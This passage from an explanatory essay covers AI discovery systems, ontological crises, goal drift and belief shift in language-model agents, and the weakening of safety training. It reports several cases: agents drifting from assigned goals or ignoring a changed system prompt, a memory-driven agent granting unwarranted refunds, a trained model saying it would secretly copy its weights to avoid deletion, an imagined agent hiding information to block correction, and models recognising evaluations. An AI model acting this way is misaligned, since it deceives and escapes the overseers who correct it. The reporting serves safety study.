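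Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that these ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals. But the judge was also a language model, so the rise shows only that this model preferred the later hypotheses. Human experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from a random ordering.

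The laboratory results are stronger evidence. Several of the drugs and combinations that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells in the laboratory at realistic doses. It also proposed that certain pieces of mobile bacterial DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses, a hypothesis that matched another group's then-unpublished experiments. All these hypotheses connected things that biologists had already named.

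*Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a system that proposes a hypothesis and an experiment, analyses the data after people run the experiment in the laboratory, and updates the hypothesis. The team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, as a candidate.

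Kosmos, a related system from the company Edison Scientific, keeps a more elaborate record. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) call it a structured world model. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, adds summaries of the results to the world model, and queries it to choose the next tasks. In an average run, Kosmos completed about 200 tasks, ran about 42,000 lines of code and read about 1,500 papers. The record counts as a world model in the sense used here because Kosmos uses it to choose its actions.

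In one run, researchers gave Kosmos data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked why ageing harms neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease appears early. Kosmos found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in hardier ones but became less active with age. A literature search showed that the gene encodes a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and dropped the idea when it found that nine others had declined too. It then proposed that the fats end up on the outside and act as an "eat me" signal to the brain's immune cells. Genes for detecting and acting on that signal had indeed become more active in those cells.

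A second mouse dataset showed the same pattern more weakly, and human data showed a similar trend. The evidence is a correlation in gene activity and does not show immune cells removing the neurons. Still, Kosmos revised its hypothesis in response to the data. The flippases and the signal were already known, and Kosmos proposed the link between them and the vulnerable neurons.

To measure accuracy, scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The number of statements of each type follows from the published percentages:

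| Type of statement | Accurate | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos is weakest at interpretation, although with only 19 interpretive statements its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths. A change in its concepts would also appear in its interpretations. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Separate runs on the same question may lead to different discoveries, and the wording of the objective can change the direction of the research.

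Edison Scientific has since redesigned the system. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent agent that has its own world model, writes its own code, discusses the approach with scientists and responds to feedback as it works. It describes the world model as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out, which is closer to the usual meaning of the term than a store of summaries. It gives no new accuracy figures.

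### Checks before the next experiment

These systems differ most in what happens between forming a hypothesis and acting on it.

| System | Who sets the goal | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory optimiser | Operators choose the target and the variables | The experimental result updates the probabilities |
| AlphaEvolve | The user writes the evaluator | The evaluator scores every program |
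| AlphaProof | People supply the statement | Lean checks every proof |
| Co-Scientist | A scientist states the goal and can redirect the work | Other agents review each hypothesis, and scientists decide what to test |
| Robin | Its team chose the disease | People run the experiments |
| Kosmos, 2025 | A scientist writes the objective | No person can step in between cycles |
| Kosmos, 2026 | A scientist, in conversation | A scientist can give feedback during the work |

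The 2025 version of Kosmos is the most worrying case. If three successive interpretations each had an independent 57.9% chance of being right, all three would be right only 19% of the time. A real run should do better because later analyses can catch earlier mistakes, as happened with the flippases. But a scientist could not correct a bad interpretation until Kosmos had worked on it for several more cycles. Checking afterwards was also slow, because an average report contained three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each.

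Co-Scientist's review agents catch some errors. Gottweis and colleagues found that giving the reviewer search tools prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. But a reviewer built on the same model as the generator may share its blind spots, so hypotheses still need to be tested in the laboratory. Google DeepMind leaves responsibility for decisions with users and has added filters to flag unethical research goals.

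SAGA is an exception to the rule that people set the goal. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes it as able to revise its goal when intermediate results suggest that the original one may be unproductive.

### When a shorthand becomes a concept

Kosmos sometimes invents its own measurements. While studying genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, it ranked them with a formula of its own:

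score = *p* × (1 + *c* + *e*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the variant itself causes the effect, *c* counts how many of three kinds of data agree with that effect, and *e* adds up to two points for evidence about where proteins bind to the DNA. The top variant scored 6.0, the maximum. High-scoring variants had 3.3 times as much support from binding experiments as low-scoring ones, but such support adds a point to the score, so the formula itself may account for some of the difference.

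The score affected which variant Kosmos examined next, so it was an operative concept in that run. But scientists can invent a score for any dataset, and Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos's measures are often obscure even when they are statistically sound. A new variable is more likely to be a useful concept if it also helps with other problems.

Library learning turns this idea into a procedure. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, solved small programming tasks and then looked for pieces of code that its solutions shared. If naming a piece reduced the combined length of the solutions and the list of definitions, DreamCoder added it to its programming language. It then trained a neural network to use the larger language, on both real and invented tasks.

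Suppose the purchasing agent's programs use an eight-symbol expression for the time an order spends in customs. Writing it out in ten programs takes 80 symbols. Defining it once and using a one-symbol name in each program takes 8 + 10 = 18. If only one program needs the expression, the definition isn't worth adding, because it would take nine symbols instead of eight.

A name also makes new programs easier to find. With 10 basic symbols, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible programs of 12 symbols. If adding the name as an eleventh symbol shortens the required program to five symbols, there are only 11⁵, or about 161,000, to search.

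Starting from simple operations on lists, DreamCoder built a function for finding the largest number, used it to build one for the *n*th largest, and used that to sort. From a set of physics formulas, it built the basic operations on vectors and a general form of the inverse-square law. People already knew these concepts, but they were not built into DreamCoder. A later system, Stitch, was much faster at finding pieces of code shared across programs. LILO combined Stitch with a language model that wrote programs and gave each new function a readable name and description.

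The functions in DreamCoder's library can count as new concepts even though each can be expanded into the original symbols. Most definitions in mathematics can be expanded in the same way. "Prime", for example, abbreviates a longer phrase about divisors, but mathematicians rely on it heavily. The more serious limitation is that people chose DreamCoder's tasks, and its concepts were the ones those tasks called for.

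### New ideas in the proofs of autumn 2026

AI systems solved much harder problems in 2026, and mathematicians have begun to ask whether the solutions contain new concepts. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that algorithms sometimes formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human help. Two later results concerned problems that people had posed long before. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

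The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that several checking programs confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it without changing its definitions or exploiting a loophole in the software. The proof is therefore correct. Its conclusion uses only concepts mathematicians already had, so any new ones would have to be in the intermediate steps.

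The outline of the argument is known and descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem. Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new. Claude then proposed building a very long chain of theta lifts, a known construction, with about √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians. On this description, the proof contains at least one surprising new idea, though it is a new use of an existing concept.

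Opinions differ on how much such ideas are worth before people understand them. Cohn (2026) wrote in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, published in September before the Riemann proof, that AI solutions may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas" but are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. He considers an impenetrable solution barely progress, because mathematics aims at understanding. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done this. The Riemann hypothesis is still proved even if the proof doesn't meet their definition, but they are right that a certificate of correctness doesn't explain why a theorem is true.

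Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, seems to agree about the explanation. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Noam Brown of OpenAI made a broader concession about his company's model, Astra, after an earlier announcement. The Algorithmic Bridge reported him as saying that it "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

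Building a new branch of mathematics is a very high standard, since few human mathematicians have done it either. A fairer standard is introducing a definition that other people find useful, but it is too early to judge the Riemann proof that way. A Lean file of that size almost certainly contains many named definitions that Claude introduced, but no person has read it through. Researchers could start by extracting those definitions and applying the criterion from library learning, which is to test which ones shorten the proofs of other theorems.

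Someone would still need to explain a definition that passed this test. McBurnett cites a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao called for more credit for such work, including finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and their shorter versions should make it easier to see which of Claude's ideas deserve names.

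## What happens to goals when the concepts behind them change

A goal must refer to something in the agent's world model. The purchasing agent's goal refers to "delay". A robot's goal may refer to a stored code, so its planner can stop in the wrong place after its encoder changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. If an agent replaces its ontology, its original goal may have no definite meaning in the new one, and the agent can't rank its plans until it settles what the goal now means.

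One of his examples is an agent that understands classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so a goal that refers to their movement no longer refers to anything.

Splitting a category is a milder change. If the purchasing agent divides "delay" into customs time and transport time, it can still add the two, so "keep delays short" ranks orders as before. The company might now prefer a different instruction, perhaps because its contracts excuse customs delays, but the old one still has a meaning. Problems arise when the agent can't compute the old category from the new ones, or can only approximate it.

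A designer can avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, the signal only stands in for those changes, and an agent built to maximise the signal may tamper with it.

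### Translating a utility function

In his own proposal, he assumes that the goal is a utility function *U*, which gives every state in the agent's model a number, higher for better states. The old and new models each have a finite list of hidden states. For every action, a table *T* gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state.

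The procedure looks for a map *φ* that turns each new state *s* into a probability distribution over the old states *o*. The new state's utility is then an average of the old utilities:

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*o* | *s*) *U*₀(*o*)

To choose *φ*, he adds a second map in the opposite direction and requires each model to simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model with *φ*, using the old model to predict the result of an action, and translating that prediction back should give a result close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the models should also predict the same observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and searches for the two maps with the smallest total.

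He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The best maps from ten runs matched each end in the new model to the same end in the old one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position has 0, as most people would expect.

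The corridor is a friendly case because the goal state looks different from every other state. Suppose instead that an agent manages a small store. It rates the store 1 when full and 0 when empty, and watches the shelves through a camera that reports "stocked" or "bare". It then learns that there is a third state, "full of unsellable goods", in which the camera reports "stocked" 90% of the time because staff sometimes clear a shelf. If *φ* matches this state to "full" with probability *p* and to "empty" with probability 1 − *p*, the mismatch in observations is

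0.9 ln(0.9/*p*) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − *p*))

This is zero at *p* = 0.9. (In the full procedure, the transition tables also count and could change *p* somewhat, since unsellable goods don't run down as other goods do.) The new state gets a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The translation preserves the predictions but not the purpose of the goal, which was to have something to sell. Suppose the agent can order popular goods, which arrive with probability 0.8, and the store will be empty if they don't. Alternatively, it can fill the store with unsellable goods for certain. It values the first plan at 0.8 and the second at 0.9, so it buys the unsellable goods.

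A better search for *φ* wouldn't help, because the map depends only on how states look and how they change, and neither table includes the owner's reason for wanting a full store. An average of old utilities also can't fall below the lowest of them, which is 0 here. No map can therefore give a store full of rubbish a negative utility, though the owner may well think it is worse than an empty one.

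De Blanc offers the method as a first attempt. He calls it ad hoc, and notes that it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

### Asking people, or relying on shared concepts

The agent's goal could also be to do what its owner would approve of, instead of being a rating of states. The agent would learn what its owner would approve of from what people say and do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for machines of roughly this kind, which stay uncertain about what people want. If such an agent discovered the concept "full of unsellable goods", it would treat how to rate such states as an open question and ask.

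That works for the store because the owner understands the new state as soon as someone describes it. It works less well when nobody has a word for the agent's new category. The pointer to human judgement also consists of concepts, such as "owner" and "approve", which can shift too. Cursor's reward was a crude pointer to its users' approval, and Composer learned to satisfy it by asking questions instead of editing.

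A more optimistic view is that capable learners converge on similar concepts, because some ways of dividing up the world make prediction easier for any learner. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls a version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is right, any good model of a shop will contain something like "goods that sell", and the agent only has to find that concept in the model.

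The systems described so far give mixed support for convergence. DreamCoder arrived at the vector operations that physicists use, but the orbit models learned either the ellipse or the force, depending on how much of the past their input covered. Even complete convergence wouldn't determine what the owner's instruction refers to, because a model that contains both "full" and "full of goods that sell" still has to connect the instruction to one of them.

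### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Language-model agents don't store an explicit utility for each state, so experimenters mostly study the agents' behaviour. But the same change in behaviour can have different causes. Suppose the purchasing agent, still under instructions to keep delays short, starts booking slow, cheap freight. Its concept of delivery may have changed, so that it now counts an order as delivered once the goods leave the factory. Its goal may have changed to keeping costs low. Or it may be continuing the pattern of forty earlier orders in its context, all of which used cheap freight.

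If an agent's concept has changed, the change should show in new cases, including in other tasks. If its goal has changed, the agent should work towards the new outcome by steps that its history doesn't contain. If the agent is imitating its history, it follows whatever is there, sensible or not. Few experiments separate these three possibilities cleanly.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

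Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its assigned goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it in four models from 2024, each managing a simulated fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news stories then pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of available money that the agent puts into stocks suited to its assigned goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 0.2.

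When the goal was stated plainly, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, such as an email about struggling pension funds, worked better than blunt demands. A system prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its one goal removed nearly all the drift.

In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Even with the firmer prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, and after 64 quarters it was only slightly slow to sell old holdings. In general, the agents were worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

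Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift in nearly every case, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of strings. An agent that copies gibberish can't trade and automatically gets the maximum score, so a high score in this test is evidence of copying rather than a new goal. The models susceptible to this were mostly the ones that had drifted before, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

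One result fits a changed goal better. When the researchers asked the agents at the end of a run what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named something other than its assignment. But a model that continues a pattern will probably describe that pattern when asked, so this is only weak evidence that its goal had changed.

### Drift that one agent inherits from another

Newer models do far better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure.

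The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before answering drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the instructions. If an operator replaces a weak model with a strong one mid-job, the strong model could therefore continue the weak one's mistakes.

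Some of this drift looks more like a misread instruction than a new goal. In the hardest version, most models put each quarter's new money into the correct stocks but left the old holdings alone, which still counts as drift. When the prompt explicitly required reinvesting existing holdings too, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to near-perfect. The pressure test also used a single drifted history, so an oddity in it could have affected every model.

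The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than running a portfolio. The two goals may also differ in how much pressure it takes to push the models toward them.

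The trading experiments are good evidence of imitation and of incomplete instructions, but they offer little evidence that any agent acquired a new goal. They also don't test for new concepts, since the meanings of "profit" and "emissions" didn't change during the experiments.

### Belief shift after long reading and debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, looked at opinions instead of assignments. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and asked again. They also gave it tasks in which the choice of a tool implies an opinion, much as choosing a vegan restaurant does. In the debates, two models argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and then answered survey questions. The share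 of answers and choices that changed was:

| Model | Debate, stated view | Debate, action | Reading, stated view | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

A model's stated views and its actions don't always change together. In the debates, Claude changed its actions more often than its stated views, and DeepSeek did the opposite. Under one-sided persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who checks an agent only by asking its opinion would miss part of the change. The debates and the readings covered different topics, so the columns don't show that arguing changes a model more than reading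 does.

To see which part of a text mattered, the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. With three conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on ten topics. It still changed 90% when the researchers removed the 200 most relevant sentences, and also when it read only those 200 sentences. The researchers conclude from the first of these tests that the general framing of the text is responsible, but for Grok 4, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the book alone seems to have been enough.

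A model can change its answer on gun control without changing what it counts as a gun, so these are shifts of opinion, not ontology. It is harder to tell whether the shifts are sincere or the model is just continuing the text, because a conservative answer is likely to follow 80,000 words of conservative argument. The change in tool choices suggests that the model is doing more than continuing the text, though the text could influence those choices in the same way.

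A test on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog compared models that had a false fact in their prompt with models that had trained on many invented documents supporting it. When an opponent challenged the fact, the prompted models largely gave it up and the trained ones kept it. One trained model, a version of Qwen3-32B, still recommended baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If reading long texts affects models the way prompted facts do, much of the shift that Geng and colleagues measured should disappear under questioning.

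### Misevolution in agents with memory

When an agent saves its experience, that experience can affect its behavior in later sessions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise without an attacker while an agent improves itself.

One agent in the study, which used Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a standard set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced what was requested. The weights hadn't changed, and the strategies came from ordinary programming tasks. The most likely explanation is that pages of problem-solving advice make the agent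 more inclined to solve whatever problem it is given. That would change the agent's priorities while leaving its concept of harm intact, but the test doesn't check whether this is what happened.

Another experiment came closer to a changed goal. A customer-service agent stored its past actions and the customer ratings they received. For about 50 rounds, its behaviour on ten test queries stayed stable. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had begun to treat refunds as the way to earn ratings. In 40 hand-written cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to choose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the company. For example, one medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Without the memory, none of the models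 acted unsafely in these cases.

An agent that offers refunds nobody has asked for is pursuing ratings, regardless of its instructions. The new goal exists only in the stored records, so deleting them removes it. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules lowered the unsafe share from 71.8% to 51.4% on average and raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, but both agents still did much worse than they had without memories.

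Shao and colleagues also describe a failure that does concern concepts. An agent wrote a tool to remove personal information from customer data, using a fixed list of what counts as personal, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records, but the list didn't include age or postcode, which can identify a patient in combination. The goal of protecting people's identity stayed the same, but the agent had defined "personal information" with a list that suited customer data and not medical records. This is the opposite of an ontological crisis, because the agent's category should have changed and didn't.

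### Safety training wears away under later training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this even when the new material is harmless. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this loss by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on one subject after another. Their safety score averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is, and how free it is of social bias.

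| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Programming | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor first finds the directions in weight space that matter most for safe answers, then removes most of the part of each training step that lies along them. Suppose a model has only two adjustable weights and its refusals depend on the first. If a batch of legal questions calls for a change of (3, 4), SafeAnchor applies roughly (0, 4). After training on each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and retrains it briefly on safety examples if refusals have fallen too far. After three subjects, the model scored 61.4 on those subjects, slightly below the 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

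Replay can work just as well in simpler conditions. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave a related model its safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Afterwards, 66.0% of harmful requests succeeded. When they mixed in 250 of the original safety examples and penalised the model for departing from its earlier outputs on them, only 0.5% succeeded, but mathematics accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, replay still held successful attacks to 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 1.3%.

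Guo and colleagues got much less benefit from mixing in safety examples, ending at 64.8 after three subjects. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Alssum and colleagues trained on one task instead of three, replayed examples from the same set that had made the model safe, and didn't count truthfulness or bias, where examples of refusal offer little protection.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that some harmless training examples weaken a model's refusals far more than others. They ranked 15,000 ordinary instructions by how much each would change the model's weights, then trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 at a time. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time before this training, 18.4% after training on the examples that would change the weights most, 12.7% after a random selection and 5.8% after examples from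 the middle of the ranking. The most damaging examples tended to be questions with very short answers, such as arithmetic, which differ from the fuller answers the model had learned to give in safety training. Learning to give short answers seems to have moved the model back towards its state before safety training.

This makes it unlikely that the models adopted harmful goals from what they read. They lost the habit of refusing, much as other networks lose French grammar. But an attack success rate doesn't show whether a model's concepts have changed so that it no longer recognises a harmful request, or whether it recognises the request and answers anyway.

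Shao and colleagues found the same decline in safety in models that trained on programming tasks they had set for themselves. The decline was gradual, over 200 steps, whereas the agent with the refund in its memory became unsafe suddenly. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which suggests that protecting safe behaviour during training is more effective than repairing it later.

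### New facts in the weights

Concepts are more likely to change when the training material is about the world. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* describes a 2025 experiment in which a model was trained on a single odd text featuring the word "vermilion" and then used the word for the colour of skin, sand and polluted water, which had nothing to do with the text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) studies this spillover systematically by teaching open models false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, and checking what happens to other facts. It reports that well-known facts spread more errors than lesser-known ones.

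These side effects involve facts and words. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports a deeper change, in how models represent truth. Linear probes separated true and false statements less well in models trained on false facts than in models trained on neutral information. Of the results here, this is the most direct sign of a change in an important internal category, though the representation may not affect the models' behavior.

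*Learning New Facts Can Change LLM Behavior* (Juggins, 2026) tests whether a new belief changes how a model behaves. Qwen3-32B was trained on 6,903 invented documents reporting that a research consortium had concluded in 2027 that the most advanced language models are moral persons. The model readily adopted this belief and defended it on most tests of belief. When asked about an AI that had stolen its user's bitcoin because it resented unpaid, degrading work, the trained model sided with the AI in 38% of answers, while the original model almost never did. Simply putting the consortium's findings in the prompt had an even larger effect.

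An automated auditor then held long conversations with the model. When the subject was AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the consortium's finding covered only 11 other systems. It also said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, some of which gave it the chance to act on behalf of an AI, it behaved much like the original model. A sixth scenario was hard to interpret because the model kept inventing tool calls. With about five conversations per scenario, small differences would have been easy to miss.

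The training changed who the model counted as a person, at least when a cue such as "2027" led it to draw on the documents. This change matters for goals because many instructions require a model to avoid harming people. In the workplace scenarios, though, the wider category made no visible difference to the model's behavior. In Haslanger's terms, the manifest concept changed more than the operative one.

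### Goals that stay fixed when people want to change them

A stable goal is undesirable if the goal is wrong. In the store, the owner will eventually notice the unsellable goods and want to lower their rating from 0.9 to 0. The agent would then order popular goods, a plan that scores 0.8 under its present utility function, instead of filling the store with rubbish, which scores 0.9. Because the correction leads to a score 0.1 lower, an agent that takes its own future choices into account has a reason to prevent it, for instance by not reporting what is on the shelves. An agent whose goal refers to the owner's judgement has no such reason, because the correction gives it a better idea of what it is supposed to achieve.

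Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist goal drift may be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let their overseers correct them. They add that today's agents are less dangerous partly because they can't stick to a deceptive plan for long. In one of their tests, each model managed a fund for profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The reasoning version of Claude mostly switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

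The two models that failed may have done so for reasons other than defending their old goal. The researchers changed the prompt without announcing it in the conversation, so the models may not have registered the change. The emails in the second phase also argued for profit, and pattern-matching could produce the same result here as it did in the drift experiments. Overseers face the same practical problem either way, because the new instruction had no effect.

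Encouragingly, GPT-5.1 kept its assigned goal under pressure, recovered from another agent's drift, and changed course when the system prompt changed. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, it followed the system prompt in every run. An agent can evidently be both steady and corrigible if it prioritizes the right source of instructions, at least when the instructions are this clear. These traits don't align as neatly in other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched goals promptly when the system prompt changed, but usually followed the user when the user and system prompt conflicted.

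Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others as evidence that language models sometimes also resist more deliberately, trying to keep their values from being modified even when they aren't prompted to. The model that Juggins trained said it would resist if its developer tried to use retraining to change its wish to preserve itself. It said it would argue and propose alternatives, but that the developer could override it. It also said that disabling a shutdown mechanism would be wrong. In the scenario where it had access to its shutdown script, it behaved much as the original model did.

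## Overseeing a system that changes after it was tested

Someone has to notice when an agent's goal drifts or its refusals weaken, but most formal checks happen before release. Evaluators test a developer's model and write a report, and then the developer releases the model. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, this works only if people use the same model that the evaluators tested. If the model learns from its users, it keeps changing after release, and the report gradually stops describing the model in use.

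### How fast a test result ages

Cursor replaces Composer's weights about every five hours. If outside evaluators spend two weeks (336 hours) testing a copy, their results will describe a model about 67 versions old on the day they finish. If they always start again at once on the newest version, their latest finished report will be between about 67 and 134 versions behind.

Sixty-seven small updates may change a model less than one big one, so the number of updates is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. But small changes can add up unnoticed. Suppose a model helps with 2% of harmful requests when evaluators test it, and each update adds 0.05 percentage points. A test with 1,000 harmful requests has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is far too large to detect the effect of one update. After 67 updates the rate is above 5%, an increase the same test would easily detect.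 An operator who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would probably miss it.

The Initiative describes three ways its imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, could change like this without an attacker. It might learn from legitimate conversations with security researchers and get better at exploiting software flaws. It might notice that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and start giving way whenever someone objects. Or it might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and be more careful with them than with ordinary users. These are thought experiments, but harmless fine-tuning has measurably reduced models' refusals, which makes the second easy to believe.

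More testing doesn't solve the third problem, and could make it worse if the developer trains on the evaluators' sessions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 already considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

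An evaluation covers a combination of weights, harness and stored notes, and a change to any of them can make it out of date. The coding agent that saved its own strategies refused far fewer harmful requests afterwards, although its weights hadn't changed, and GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on what its harness preserved. The Initiative treats the evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next version comes out, but the evaluation of an agent with memory can go out of date sooner.

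### What an overseer can do with each kind of store

If the purchasing agent has learned to separate customs time from transport time, the company's options depend on where the agent keeps that distinction.

| Where the revision is | Read it | Log it | Compare versions | Roll back | Delete only this revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notes and programs | Yes | Every edit | Line by line | Yes | Yes |
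| Opaque reasoning state | No | Only the messages and actions around it | By behaviour | Only if the vendor lets users resume from an earlier point | No |
| Weights shared by all users | No | Training data and checkpoints | By behaviour | Yes, for everyone at once | No reliable method |
| Weights for one team | No | Training data and checkpoints, team by team | By behaviour, team by team | Yes, for that team | No reliable method |
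| Learned simulator | Only through its forecasts | Every forecast and its error | By forecasts for the same situations | Yes, with a saved checkpoint | No reliable method |

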